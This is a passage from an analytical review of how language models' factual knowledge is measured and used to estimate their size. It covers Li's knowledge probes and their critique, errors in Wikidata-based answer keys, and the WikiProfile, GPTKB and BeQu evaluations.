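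Li had chosen the scoring rule by how well the scores fitted models of known size, which is a weak guide to how well it works for larger models. With half a point deducted, the fit with the floor had an R² of 0.920 and put GPT-5.5 at 8.3 trillion parameters. Without the floor, the R² was 0.878 and the estimate was 3.1 trillion.

The revised paper drops the deduction, so the floor no longer matters. Scoring without the deduction gave an estimate of 7.6 trillion in Li's reply, but it gives 4.7 trillion in the revised paper. Changes to the questions and the set of open models presumably account for the difference. The new range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion includes the original estimate of 9.7 trillion, and its lower end is close to Sturgeon and Chan's estimate. The revision therefore does little to settle which of the two estimates was more accurate.

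### What survived the check

Sturgeon and Chan confirmed that scores on the test correlate closely with the size of open models, with an R² between 0.78 and 0.92 depending on the scoring rule. They also largely accept the claim that the test predicts size better than standard tests such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

They were more cautious about mixture-of-experts models. In Li's revised results, the total number of parameters predicts these models' scores better (R² 0.67) than the number active for each token (0.41), which suggests that facts are spread over the whole model. But most of the active counts lie between 10 and 40 billion, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation. In the first version, the typical error in predicting size was only about 13% larger with active parameters than with total parameters.

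The result that held up best is that newer models did not clearly recall more facts than older models of the same size. Li compared 100 open models released between 27 September 2023 and 12 June 2026 and found that, at a given size, scores rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. An earlier proposal, the densing law, holds that the size needed for a given ability halves about every three and a half months. If that applied to factual recall, scores would have risen by 1.3 points a month, or 15 a year.

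Sturgeon and Chan repeated the analysis on the first version's data, adjusting for developer and model family. They also ran it without the open reference models, and with and without the floor. The gain stayed close to zero every time. They point out that the densing law was never meant to cover factual recall, so Li has not refuted it in general. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, open models did improve by about 2 points a month at a given size.

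A slow gain in recall is still possible. The upper end of Li's interval is about 4 points a year, equal to the gain from making a model nearly twice as large. The period is also short, and it begins after much of the improvement from OPT to Gemma on BEAR. But from late 2023 on, developers seem to have become far better at training small models to reason without becoming much better at getting them to store facts.

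### Refusals

If wrong answers lose no points, a model that says "I don't know" scores the same as one that gives a wrong year. But some guesses are right, so a cautious model looks smaller than one that guesses, even if both have stored the same facts.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On level 5, the older model refused 15% of the questions and the newer one refused 85%. The older model answered 77% of the level-5 questions correctly and only 8% wrongly, so it was not just guessing. Li's formula gives an estimate of about 1.1 trillion parameters for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 49 billion for Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 may have stored fewer facts, which Li cannot test, but a 22-fold difference in size is hard to believe.

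DeepSeek V4 Pro is stronger evidence because its weights are public and the same in both of its modes. It has 1.6 trillion parameters. With reasoning, it scored 77.3%, which the formula converts to 2.2 trillion parameters. Without reasoning, it scored 60.1%, which converts to 181 billion. On level 5, it refused about 64% of the questions without reasoning and 4% with it. This is an extreme case, as reasoning added only 2.3 points on average across 30 pairs of models and nothing on level 7.

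Developers differ in how they train models to handle such questions. On levels 5 to 7, when Google's smaller Gemma models didn't give the right answer, they gave a wrong one 89 to 97% of the time. Claude models gave a wrong one 11% of the time on average and otherwise refused.

Deducting points for wrong answers shifts the advantage to cautious models, so it doesn't solve the problem. With no deduction, the estimate is 2.2 trillion parameters for GPT-4.1, which almost never refuses, and 0.54 trillion for Claude Opus 4.7, which often does. With one point deducted and the floor in place, both estimates are 1.2 trillion. With two points deducted, the estimate is 1.5 trillion for Opus 4.7 and 1.3 trillion for GPT-4.1. Li therefore treats the estimates for models that often refuse as lower limits.

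### Page views, sitelinks and the particular fact

The Wikidata questions are also useful apart from the size estimates. For each question, Li compared the share of models that answered correctly with how well known the subject is.

The share had a correlation of 0.502 with the logarithm of the subject's number of sitelinks. For the 78 questions where Li also had English Wikipedia page views, the correlation with page views was 0.774, and adding sitelinks did not improve the prediction. English page views are probably the better guide to how much English text mentions a subject. The comparison covers only one in seven of the Wikidata questions, so it supports page views as the better measure but does not establish how much better they are.

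A correlation of 0.774 looks much stronger than the 0.4 that Mallen and colleagues found for GPT-3 on PopQA, partly because they predicted whether one model would get one question right. The share of correct answers across many models averages out the luck in individual answers.

Even a good measure of the subject misses differences between facts about it. Li compared questions whose answer is a name with questions whose answer is a founding year:

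| Sitelinks of the subject | Questions | Names answered correctly | Years answered correctly | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 126 | 29.9% | 25.9% | 4.0 |
| 6–15 | 127 | 61.4% | 53.3% | 8.1 |
| 16 or more | 39 | 72.8% | 47.3% | 25.5 |

Thousands of texts mention a famous bridge, but few say when it opened, so fame adds many more mentions of the name than of the year. The drop from 53.3% to 47.3% for the best-known subjects is less certain, because that group has only 39 questions and some old institutions have more than one defensible founding date. Models also tend to invent years, giving wrong answers to between 37% and 47% of the year questions, compared with less than 1% of those about capitals.

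The type of subject matters too. Li worked out how far models did better or worse on each type than its sitelinks would predict:

| Question | Number | Difference from prediction, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Founding year of a journal | 40 | +20.1 |
| Founding year of a university | 60 | +11.7 |
| Founding year of a museum | 37 | −10.2 |
| Founding year of a sports club | 37 | −14.4 |
| Opening year of a bridge | 20 | −21.9 |
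| Founding year of a place | 44 | −31.0 |

A journal and a town with the same number of sitelinks thus differ by 51 points in how often models know their founding dates. Li's convincing explanation for towns is that the founding date usually appears in the history section of the town's Wikipedia article, while most other texts mention the town when discussing weather, sport or transport.

Li attributes the result for journals to citations, which repeat a journal's name alongside years of publication. Those years are when articles were published, not when the journal was founded, but citations may still help because they often include a volume number. If a journal publishes one volume a year and volume 50 appeared in 1998, the first came out in 1949. A model trained on many citations could partly work out the founding year this way, which would make that fact less incompressible than Li intended.

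The questions about computer scientists gave a similar result to those from Wikidata. A researcher's citation count had a correlation of 0.575 with the share of models that recognised them. Tri Dao had only about 3,000 citations in Li's data, yet every model recognised the name. Dao created FlashAttention, a method for speeding up language models that appears in many tutorials and software documentation pages.

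Li concludes that the best predictor would be the number of documents that state the fact and connect it to the right name. Li did not count such documents, but the conclusion fits the results of Kandpal and colleagues, who counted documents that mention both the subject and the answer. Two sets of questions about equally popular subjects may therefore still differ greatly in difficulty. A comparison of common and rare subjects is fair only if both groups contain the same types of fact about the same types of thing.

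### Redrawing a leaked test

If the questions get into training text, later models may score well without being larger. Li recommends keeping them private for this reason, but released them so that others could check the results. A Stanford University lab has since published models' responses to individual questions, and AIMS's *IKP* page lists 170 models and all 1,400 questions.

Li responds that the procedure matters more than any one set of questions. A researcher can create a new test in a few hours of computing by running the same Wikidata queries on different items and sorting the results with the reference models. A model that does much better on the published questions than on new ones drawn in the same way was probably trained on the published ones.

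Finding hard questions takes many candidates. In one round, Li drew 250 candidates from Wikidata and got 68 for levels 6 and 7. Rewording can also change a question's level. When Li added a detail such as the country to identify the subject, about 30% of the level-7 candidates became easy enough for level 5. Every new or reworded question therefore has to be tested on the reference models, and someone still has to check the answers by hand.

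The reference models are another limitation. Anyone can download the five that set levels 1 to 5, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, which sets level 6, runs only on Google's servers. If Google withdraws it, nobody will be able to set level 6 in the same way, and scores on a new test will not be directly comparable with the old ones.

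## The errors found in obscure Wikidata facts

An error in an obscure Wikidata item, such as a wrong founding year for a small college, can last for years because hardly anyone looks at the item. A wrong birth date for a famous singer will probably be noticed, since many people view that item. Li's test of obscure facts relies on rarely viewed items, so after a first round of testing, Li checked the Wikidata questions at the three hardest levels (341 in the final set) against Wikipedia and other web sources. Sturgeon and Chan later looked for faults at all seven levels.

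### Wrong, stale, ambiguous and contested answers

Some values in Wikidata are wrong. It gave 2015 as the founding year of Makran Medical College in Pakistan, while Wikipedia gives 2017. Other errors come from misunderstanding the relation. Wikidata named Susse Frères, the foundry that cast Alberto Giacometti's sculpture *L'Homme qui marche I*, as its creator. For the film *Lady Snowblood*, it listed the illustrator of the original manga as screenwriter instead of Norio Osada.

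An answer key (the stored answers used for marking) can be wrong even when Wikidata is right. Wikidata correctly lists 1947 as the founding year of the George Eastman Museum, but Li's program picked up 1905, the date of the building.

A stale value is one that was once correct. For example, Wikidata still listed Los Gatos as the headquarters of Roku, a video-streaming company, after Roku moved to San Jose in 2019. If the answer key uses the old value, a model trained on text about the move is marked wrong for answering San Jose.

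An ambiguous name can spoil a question even if the stored value is correct, and Li found this fault more often than any other. "In what year was Putnam founded?" was meant to be about a town in Connecticut, but Florida has a Putnam County. Titles of religious paintings are the worst case, since dozens of painters produced a "Madonna and Child". Sometimes the namesake is far better known than the intended subject. A question about "South Island" referred to an island in Lake Turkana in Kenya, and one about "St. Lawrence University" to a university in Kampala.

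Some answers are contested, and looking them up does not settle them. Wikidata lists Cape Plaka, in Crimea, under Ukraine. Most countries recognise Crimea as Ukrainian, but Russia has occupied it since 2014, and a model may answer "Russia". Wikidata also lists Loaita Cay, in the Spratly Islands, under Vietnam, although China and the Philippines claim it too.

Many disputes are not political. The Cinémathèque de Tanger has three founders, but the answer key listed only one. Sturgeon and Chan cite the nursing school at the University of Texas at Austin, whose expected founding year is 1890. The school opened that year in Galveston, but the Austin campus offered its first nursing courses in 1960 and formally took in the program in 1976. Models often give one of these later years.

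### Pass rates by relation

To replace faulty questions, Li drew new candidates from Wikidata in ten rounds and looked up the answers to those that proved hard enough. Li reports the share that passed for each type of fact:

| Relation | Passed the web check | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| River mouth (what a river flows into) | 100% | None found |
| Founding year | About 95% | Wrong date field extracted |
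| Country of a cape, island, lake or mountain | 75–100% | Disputed territory |
| Film director | 67–100% | Several films with one title |
| Founder | 75% | An organisation listed instead of a person |
| Creator of a sculpture | About 70% | Foundry listed instead of the sculptor |
| Creator of a painting | About 70% | Nearly every title shared with other works |
| Screenwriter | 50% | Author of the story listed instead |
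| Headquarters | 25% | Out of date |

For a tenth relation, "named after", Li reports only mixed results. One Thai place was named after itself.

These percentages are based on very few checks. Li reports about 120 in total, an average of 12 per relation, but does not give the number for each relation. If 12 out of 12 river questions passed, the true share of faulty ones could still be above 20%, since a relation with 22% faulty answers would produce a perfect result about one time in 20. If 3 out of 12 headquarters questions passed, the 95% interval for the true pass rate would run from about 5% to 57%. The table is good evidence that headquarters are less reliable than river mouths, but the order of the relations in the middle could easily change with more checks.

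In the four rounds with a broad mix of relations, 62% to 72% of the checked candidates passed. In two later rounds, Li used only the relations that had done best so far, and 29 of 30 passed.

A fact passes when other sources agree with Wikidata, but those sources can also be wrong. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) examined about 1,500 Wikipedia articles on people and found that roughly 27% of the claims in the main text had no support in the cited sources that a program could retrieve. Many of these claims are probably true, but a disagreement between Wikidata and Wikipedia does not by itself show which is right.

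### Three counts of ambiguous questions

Estimates of how many questions have ambiguous names range from 5% to 12%, largely because each count used a different rule:

| Count | Questions covered | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, before the repair | Wikidata questions at levels 5–7 | The bare name does not identify the subject | About 12% |
| Sturgeon and Chan, after the repair | All 557 Wikidata questions | At least two other items have the same label | 45 (8.1%) |
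| Li, for the revised paper | All 557 Wikidata questions | At least two items of the same type share the label, and the question adds no identifying detail | 29 (5.2%) |

The first count covers only hard questions, whose subjects are more likely to have namesakes, and was made before Li reworded many of them. The later counts include easier questions, such as the one about the capital of Norway.

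Sturgeon and Chan's rule uses only labels, so it can flag a town that shares its name with two films even if the question says it is about a town. It also misses a bridge with just one namesake, and it would not match "Putnam" with "Putnam County" because the labels differ. Li's later rule deals with the first two problems but accepts any question that includes an identifying detail, even if that detail is not enough. None of the three rules would catch the nursing school, because the ambiguity is in the word "founded" rather than the name.

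The 29 questions are among the 89 that Li removed from the revised analysis. The others are 59 questions about computer scientists who share a name and one handwritten question with a wrong answer. Removing all 89 raised the R² between score and model size from 0.900 to 0.910 and changed the size estimates for leading models by less than 5%. Ambiguous names therefore had little effect on the comparison between models, but they matter more when testing whether a model has learned a particular fact.

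Pine AI's code repository, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes (IKP)* (2026), contains a cleaned file of 1,311 questions, but its example run still uses all 1,400, including the faulty ones.

### Adding a detail without giving away the answer

Li distinguishes between things that share a name by adding detail from another Wikidata field to the question. The Putnam question now asks about the town of Putnam in Connecticut. A question about a painter can include the date of the work, as in "Who painted the 1522 painting 'The Virgin of Carmel'?" Common film titles such as "Night Train" need a year, a country and a genre.

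Which detail to add to an ambiguous question depends on the question. Sturgeon and Chan found one that asked which country Cape Simpson is in. The expected answer was Greenland, but Alaska and Antarctica also have a Cape Simpson. Naming the country would give the answer away, and naming a region within Greenland would nearly do so. For the river Běla, naming the country wouldn't give the answer away, but it wouldn't identify the river either, because Czechia has several rivers of that name.

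Even a detail from another field can help a model guess. For example, the date 1522 rules out every painter who was not active then. Such hints partly explain why about 30% of Li's reworded candidates for the hardest level dropped to level 5. About 5% more gave inconsistent results across the reference models.

Li handled other faults differently. Where Wikidata had several founding dates for a museum, Li used the one with the most references and dropped the question if that did not single out one date. Li also dropped Loaita Cay and told the marking model to accept any of several joint founders or authors. That instruction did not fully solve the problem, since Sturgeon and Chan still found a film with four credited screenwriters and only one in the answer key.

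Li made 119 changes, rewording 64 questions, replacing 51 and correcting the answers to 4. Li went through more than 1,300 candidates to find the replacements. Before the audit, every Wikidata question at the two hardest levels asked for a founding year. Afterwards, the questions covered 16 types of fact. The greater variety had a drawback, because founding years had been among the most reliable answers.

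Correcting an answer can also change how hard a question appears to be. Li reports that all five questions with corrected answers (the list of changes includes only four) moved from level 7 to level 5. A model with about a trillion parameters could already answer them correctly when scored against the corrected answers.

### How wrong keys lower a score

A simple formula gives the size of the effect. Let *a* be the share of questions that a model would get right with a perfect key, and *e* the share of keys that are wrong. Suppose the model knows the facts behind the faulty questions as often as the others and never happens to give the same wrong answer as the key. It then earns points only where the key is right:

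measured accuracy = (1 − *e*) × *a*

The following numbers are invented:

| | Common facts | Rare facts |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 95% | 40% |
| Wrong keys | 1% | 10% |
| Measured accuracy | 94% | 36% |

The model loses about 1 point on common facts and 4 on rare ones, so the gap between them grows from 55 points to 58. The loss is the share of wrong keys times the model's true accuracy (*e* × *a*), so wrong keys lower a strong model's score more than a weak one's. A model that improved from 40% to 80% on the rare facts would appear to improve from 36% to 72%, and one that knew everything would score 90%.

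The assumption that a model never matches a wrong key is often false. An old headquarters may appear in thousands of documents, and other websites copy errors from Wikidata. If *m* is the chance that the model gives the same wrong answer as the key, the formula becomes

measured accuracy = (1 − *e*) × *a* + *e* × *m*

With *m* at 40%, the score on the rare facts is 36% + 4% = 40%. This equals the model's true accuracy, but a tenth of the points are for false answers. Ambiguous names also need the longer formula, because a model asked about Putnam will sometimes pick the town the question writer meant.

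### Why the hardest questions include the most faulty ones

A test builder who keeps the questions that models miss also keeps the faulty ones. Suppose 1,000 candidate questions include 50 with wrong keys, and the best reference model knows 90% of the facts. It misses 95 of the 950 sound questions and, under the simple assumption, all 50 faulty ones. The hardest level then has 145 questions, and 50 of them, or 34%, have a wrong key, compared with 5% of the candidates. In general, the share of wrong keys among missed questions is

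*e*′ = *e* / [*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*)]

The problem gets worse as models improve. With a reference model that knows only half of the facts, *e*′ is just under 10%, because that model misses many more sound questions.

The way questions were selected for checking probably explains much of the 25% pass rate for headquarters. From the fifth round on, all of Li's reported checks were of level-7 questions, which every reference model had missed. A large model will usually know where a company like Roku has its headquarters, so a question about it is likely to reach level 7 only if the answer key is wrong. If the best reference model knew 90% of the headquarters in the sample, 75% of the answers marked as missed would be out of date even if only 23% of all candidates were. The pass rates therefore apply to questions that models miss, and they probably make Wikidata as a whole look less reliable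 than it is.

Models' answers can help find bad keys. Li compared pairs of models from different developers on rare questions that both answered wrongly, and on average they gave the same wrong answer only about 2% of the time. So if several unrelated models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key is worth checking. Sturgeon and Chan used a similar signal on the handwritten questions, looking up those that models missed far more often than their level suggested, and found two bad keys. One gave Keokradong as the highest peak in Bangladesh, although newer surveys favour Saka Haphong.

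### Independent studies of Wikidata's quality

Studies of the whole database have mostly measured signs of quality, not the share of statements that are true. *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues, 2021) compared 311 weekly copies of the database and found 76.5 million statements that editors had removed and not restored, at a time when the database held about 1.15 billion statements. Not all of the removed statements were wrong. Almost 28% of them involved duplicate items that editors had merged, and 61.5% of the removed dates were replaced by the same date in a different format.

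A further 10 million statements had the rank "deprecated", which marks them as wrong or superseded. About 90% of these used five relations, four of them astronomical measurements such as parallax. Astronomers replace old measurements with better ones, so the number of deprecated statements is a poor guide to how often facts about other subjects, such as colleges or bridges, are wrong.

Shenoy and colleagues also tested statements against Wikidata's rules about which kinds of item a relation may link. Only 0.08% of statements broke the mandatory rules on the type of subject, and 0.76% broke the ordinary ones. A third of removed statements had broken a mandatory rule of this kind, which suggests that editors remove such errors. However, these rules cannot detect most of the faults in Li's questions, since 2015 is a valid founding date and Los Gatos is a valid place for a headquarters.

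References offer another way to judge a statement. Amaral, Piscopo and colleagues (2021) found in *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* that 77% of statements in a random fifth of Wikidata had at least one reference. They then assessed references in six languages, using paid workers and automatic checks. About 92% of the references supported their statements, and 67% came from a source that counts as authoritative under Wikipedia's guidelines.

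These encouraging figures largely describe the bulk imports that fill the database. In English, 78% of sampled references concerned biology or scientific publications. The form of the reference also mattered. When a reference linked to the Wikipedia page from which an editor had imported the statement, the page supported it 98% of the time, although Wikipedia does not count as authoritative. When a reference named a source without a link or an identifier, the checkers could confirm the statement in only 26% of cases.

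Wikidata has more than a billion statements, too many to check by hand. *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (2024) proposes using a language model to compare them with documents from the web, for example where a required reference is missing. A test builder could check a few hundred answers the same way, as long as the model relies on the documents. If it relied on memory, the test would compare other models' answers with that model's recall.

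The hand check of BEAR's larger set, which confirmed 96 of 100 facts, comes closer to measuring accuracy directly. Its result is consistent with an error rate of about 1% to 10%. The rate for obscure facts could be higher, because the set favours better-known items. Measuring the rate for obscure facts would require a random sample of them, checked before any model has answered questions about them.

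## WikiProfile and BeQu and what a missed question shows

A language model may know a fact and still miss a plain question about it, even when the name in the question is unambiguous and the answer key is right, just as people regularly fail to produce a name they would recognise at once. Researchers often conclude from such a miss that the model does not know the fact. Two test sets from 2026, WikiProfile and BeQu, address this problem in different ways. Neither uses questions built from Wikidata triples, although the web pages that BeQu checks answers against include some from Wikidata.

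### Ten questions about one fact

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces WikiProfile, which has ten questions for each of 2,150 facts found in Wikipedia articles. A shorter account for Google Research with the same title (Calderon and Yona, 2026) explains that the questions measure encoding, recall and recognition. A model encodes a fact if its weights hold it, recalls the fact if it can produce it without outside cues, and recognizes the fact if it can pick it out from several alternatives.

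One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money. The ten questions about it are:

| What they measure | Questions | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 2 | The opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and the same opening followed by a question about the bassist |
| Recall | 4 | Who the bassist was (direct) and which band he formed with the others (reverse), each in two wordings |
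| Recognition | 4 | The four recall questions with four possible answers each |

The passages average 116 words and never contain the answer. Calderon and colleagues chose this form because it resembles the text a model is trained on.

Each model answers every question eight times, and another model marks the responses. With *c* correct and *i* incorrect responses, the grade for a question is

*g* = *c* / (*c* + *i*)

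A model passes the question if *g* is above 0.5. *g* excludes refusals and partly correct answers, so a model that answers correctly once and refuses seven times gets the full score, although this is rare. The model has encoded a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding questions. It knows the fact only if it passes all four recall questions.

Calderon and colleagues test encoding without letting the model reason first, because a model might work out a fact that it hasn't stored. They test recall both with and without reasoning, which they call thinking. Each fact then gets one of five profiles:

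- **Encoding failure.** The model can't supply Paterson's name even after reading the opening of the article, and reasoning doesn't help it pass the recall questions.
- **Recall failure.** It supplies the name after the passage but fails at least one recall question, with or without reasoning.
- **Direct recall.** It supplies the name after the passage and passes all four recall questions without reasoning.
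- **Recall with thinking.** It supplies the name after the passage but passes all four recall questions only when it reasons first.
- **Inference without encoding.** It fails both encoding questions but passes the recall questions after reasoning, perhaps by combining other facts or guessing.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions, with instructions to avoid answers that the passage gives away. For example, "South Africa" is a poor answer after the words "Airlink is based in Johannesburg". The model also searched the web for other valid answers. Calderon and colleagues discarded a fact if any of its questions failed a check, and fewer than half of the 5,000 candidates remained.

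### Results for 13 models

The table shows eight of the 13 models. The five profiles add up to 100% apart from rounding.

| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
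| GPT-4.1 | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% | 4.1% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.5% | 20.3% | 19.0% | 14.0% | 3.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 23.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.4% | 3.6% | 28.9% | 56.7% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 85.2% | 0.5% |

By this measure, Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 had encoded 95%. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall about a quarter of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall about a third. Larger Gemma models had far fewer encoding failures, but recall failures were more common at 27 billion weights than at 1 billion.

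Models trained to reason before answering used reasoning to recover 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but did not know directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. For Gemini 3 Pro, 25.8% of all facts were encoded but not known directly, and reasoning recovered 58% of these, or 14.9% of all facts. Gemma 3 27B, which has no such training and was only told to reason step by step, recovered only 21% of the facts it had encoded but did not know directly.

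Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to reason gave the right answer more consistently across eight attempts when they reasoned. This suggests that reasoning did more than make their answers more varied. Variety alone would make a model more likely to hit the right answer at least once, but the model would seldom give it in most attempts. The Gemma models became less consistent when they reasoned, so varied guessing probably explains much of their gain.

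These gains are much larger than the average gain of 2.3 points that Li found from reasoning on the Incompressible Knowledge Probes, where reasoning added nothing at the hardest level. WikiProfile's facts are easier to find in training text, and its definition of knowing a fact is stricter. Reasoning can help a model recall a fact it has stored, but many of Li's hardest facts were probably never stored.

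### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues compared common and rare facts by using the most viewed and least viewed fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the common facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the common ones and 63.3% of the rare ones.

Multiplying its encoding and recall rates shows that Gemini 3 Pro both encoded and directly recalled about 84% of the common facts (0.995 × 0.846) and 60% of the rare ones (0.945 × 0.633), a difference of 24 points. That difference would shrink by about 3 points if the model had encoded rare facts as often as common ones, and by about 20 if it had recalled encoded rare facts as often as encoded common ones. Reasoning raised recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for common ones, narrowing the recall gap from 21 points to 12.5.

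On this evidence, popularity mainly affects whether a strong model can recall a fact, and has less effect on whether the model has stored it. The smaller Gemma models also stored far fewer rare facts than popular ones. The result for strong models differs from the usual interpretation of PopQA, which attributes most errors on rare subjects to missing knowledge. But "rare" covers a narrower range in WikiProfile, where every fact comes from a Wikipedia article and passed a web search for conflicting answers. Many subjects in WD-Known have no Wikipedia page.

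Reversing a question also made recall harder for 12 of the 13 models. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%. With reasoning, the gap fell from 9 points to 2. When the models chose from four answers, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about as hard for the other four.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the link in both directions but have trouble recalling it in reverse. The multiple-choice results don't require this explanation. If one of the options is "Love and Money", a model can check whether Paterson formed that band, which uses the fact in its original direction. Another option, "Friends Again", can also make the choice easier, because the question mentions it as the musicians' former band. The results show that models can use a stored fact to recognise the answer,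 but not that they have also stored the reverse. Lu and colleagues' experiments on company records suggest that models store each direction separately.

### Whether a helpful passage shows that a fact is stored

The estimate that strong models have encoded 95 to 98% of the facts depends on inferring that a model must have stored a fact if it answers correctly after being given a suitable passage. There are three reasons to think the estimate is high.

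The two definitions would produce a gap even if all the questions were equally hard. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each question, independently of the others. It passes at least one of two encoding questions 99% of the time (1 − 0.1²), but all four recall questions only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). In reality, a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the others, so the effect is smaller. It still matters for GPT-5, which failed to recall about 35% of its encoded facts directly. That figure would be 17% if only the two direct questions counted.

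The passage about Love and Money also gives the band's city, its style, the year it formed and three of its members. A model that loosely associates Paterson with Glasgow musicians of the 1980s could guess his name from these details without having stored his role in the band. Such details in a passage probably help most with obscure subjects, about which the model knows least. This could make the measured gap between the encoding rates for common and rare facts too small.

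Facts that are easier to guess from a passage may also be easier to work out by reasoning. This could partly explain why models recover 40 to 65% of encoded facts but at most 20% of the others.

But guessing from simple clues can't explain most of the result, because Gemma 3 1B read the same passages and passed at least one encoding question for only 14% of the facts. Gemini 3 Pro may have guessed correctly on more than 14%, since a larger model knows more about related things. A more direct check would use similar passages about events after a model's training data ends, because any correct answers would have to come from the passage or from inference.

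In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) ran a related check with a much smaller hint, giving 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and letting them continue. On English questions with answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. But the hint reveals part of the answer, which makes guessing easier. Someone who hears that the host of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" can guess Paris without knowing anything about those Games.

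To separate knowledge from guessing, they paired questions with the same type of answer and swapped their hints. A question about an Olympic host might come once with the start of "Paris" and once with the start of "London". They used only questions for which the correct start was not already among the model's candidates, and matched the two starts by the probability the model gave them. They then measured the model's confidence in its continuation of each start. If the hint serves only as information, the model should be equally confident after both, and so more confident after the correct one half the time.

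The four models tested this way favoured the correct start in 60 to 67% of cases, so they must have stored something about many of the answers. But they also followed false hints. Llama 3.1 8B changed its original answer in 74% of cases after a correct start and 78% after an incorrect one. So a correct answer after a hint is evidence of some stored knowledge, but only weak evidence that the model had stored that particular fact.

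This knowledge may also be of little use to someone who doesn't have the answer. When Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters and choose the most confident continuation, its answers improved little. The model usually continued its own wrong start more confidently than the right one.

### The bias of fixed questions

All the tests so far cover only the facts their designers chose. PopQA has 16 relations and BEAR has 60. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, call this an availability bias. A model may know a lot about subjects no one thought to include.

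Hu and colleagues' alternative, open-ended elicitation, is to ask the model for facts about something without specifying which ones. They had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, list triples about Vannevar Bush, then about the entities those triples mentioned, and so on. This produced GPTKB, a database of 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities. They later used the same approach for a database of 1.6 million entries. GPTKB includes 342,000 triples for historical significance, 84,000 for art style and 24,000 for hobbies, three relations for which they found no equivalent in Wikidata.

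Many of these triples were unreliable. In a sample of 1,000, web search results confirmed 31%, made another 61% plausible and contradicted 7%. Later versions did better when checked:

| Version | Triples | Triples judged true |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2024 | 101 million | 31%, by an automatic check |
| 1.5, 2025 | 100 million | 75%, by people |
| 2.0, 2026 | 38 million | 94.5%, by people |

The figures for the later versions come from *GPTKB v1.5* (2025), which used GPT-4.1, and *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026). They are not directly comparable with the first version's figures, because the automatic check for that version could confirm a triple only if a few short search results stated it. The latest version also uses descriptions to distinguish things with the same name. When an automatic judge was not given these descriptions, the share of triples it marked as true fell from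 92.8% to 80%, so ambiguous labels affect freely stated facts as well as fixed questions.

GPTKB contains statements generated by a model, and researchers can check a sample of them for errors. To find missing facts, they need an independent list for comparison.

### How BeQu scores an open answer

Luca Giordano and Simon Razniewski built such lists for BeQu, the test set they describe in *Beyond Questions*. They prompt a model to return, as triples, every fact it knows about an entity from a pool of 10,000. For each entity, a program collects the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents, about a fifth of which are Wikipedia or Wikidata pages. A language model then extracts reference facts from the article and from short extracts of the web documents, an average of about 110 per entity.

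Another model, Gemma 4 26B, judges the tested model's statements. To measure precision, it compares each statement with the ten most relevant passages and labels it as supported, contradicted or neither. Precision is the share of statements that are supported. To measure recall, it checks whether the statements, taken together, imply each reference fact. If a model makes 20 statements and the passages support 15, its precision is 75%. If its statements together imply 22 of 110 reference facts, its recall is 20%.

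In one example, the entity was a building called the Donald L. Conner House. GPT-5.4 named the wrong architect and placed the house in Norman, Oklahoma, which the reference facts contradict. Claude Opus 4.6 made only five statements and didn't mention the architect, the address or the date of construction.

The judge agreed with human checkers on 80% of 200 decisions. The rate was 84% for precision and 75% for recall, with 100 decisions each, so the true rate for recall could be from about 66% to 82%. The judge is probably more reliable at rejecting false statements than at these decisions overall. It accepted 91.5% of facts from Wikipedia that Giordano and Razniewski submitted as if a model had stated them, but only 2.2% after they replaced the objects with those of other entities.

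The reference facts are a bigger problem for recall. About 85% come from the web, and the judge could confirm only 56% of these when Giordano and Razniewski submitted them in the same way. They attribute this mostly to the search missing the relevant passage and to web facts that are garbled or about something else. A model can't be expected to state a garbled fact, so recall scores understate what models know. The judge was also sometimes too strict. One model described the Portuguese line Ramal de Braga as a railway and gave its length and operator, but the judge did not accept this as covering the reference fact that it is a branch line.

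### Results for 20 models

Giordano and Razniewski tested 20 models in September and October 2026 on a sample of 500 entities, with five runs each. The F1 score combines precision and recall, as in KAMEL.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 34.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.4% | 26.4% | 40.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 25.0% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 55.1% | 24.6% | 34.0% |
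| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.4% | 12.4% | 21.3% |
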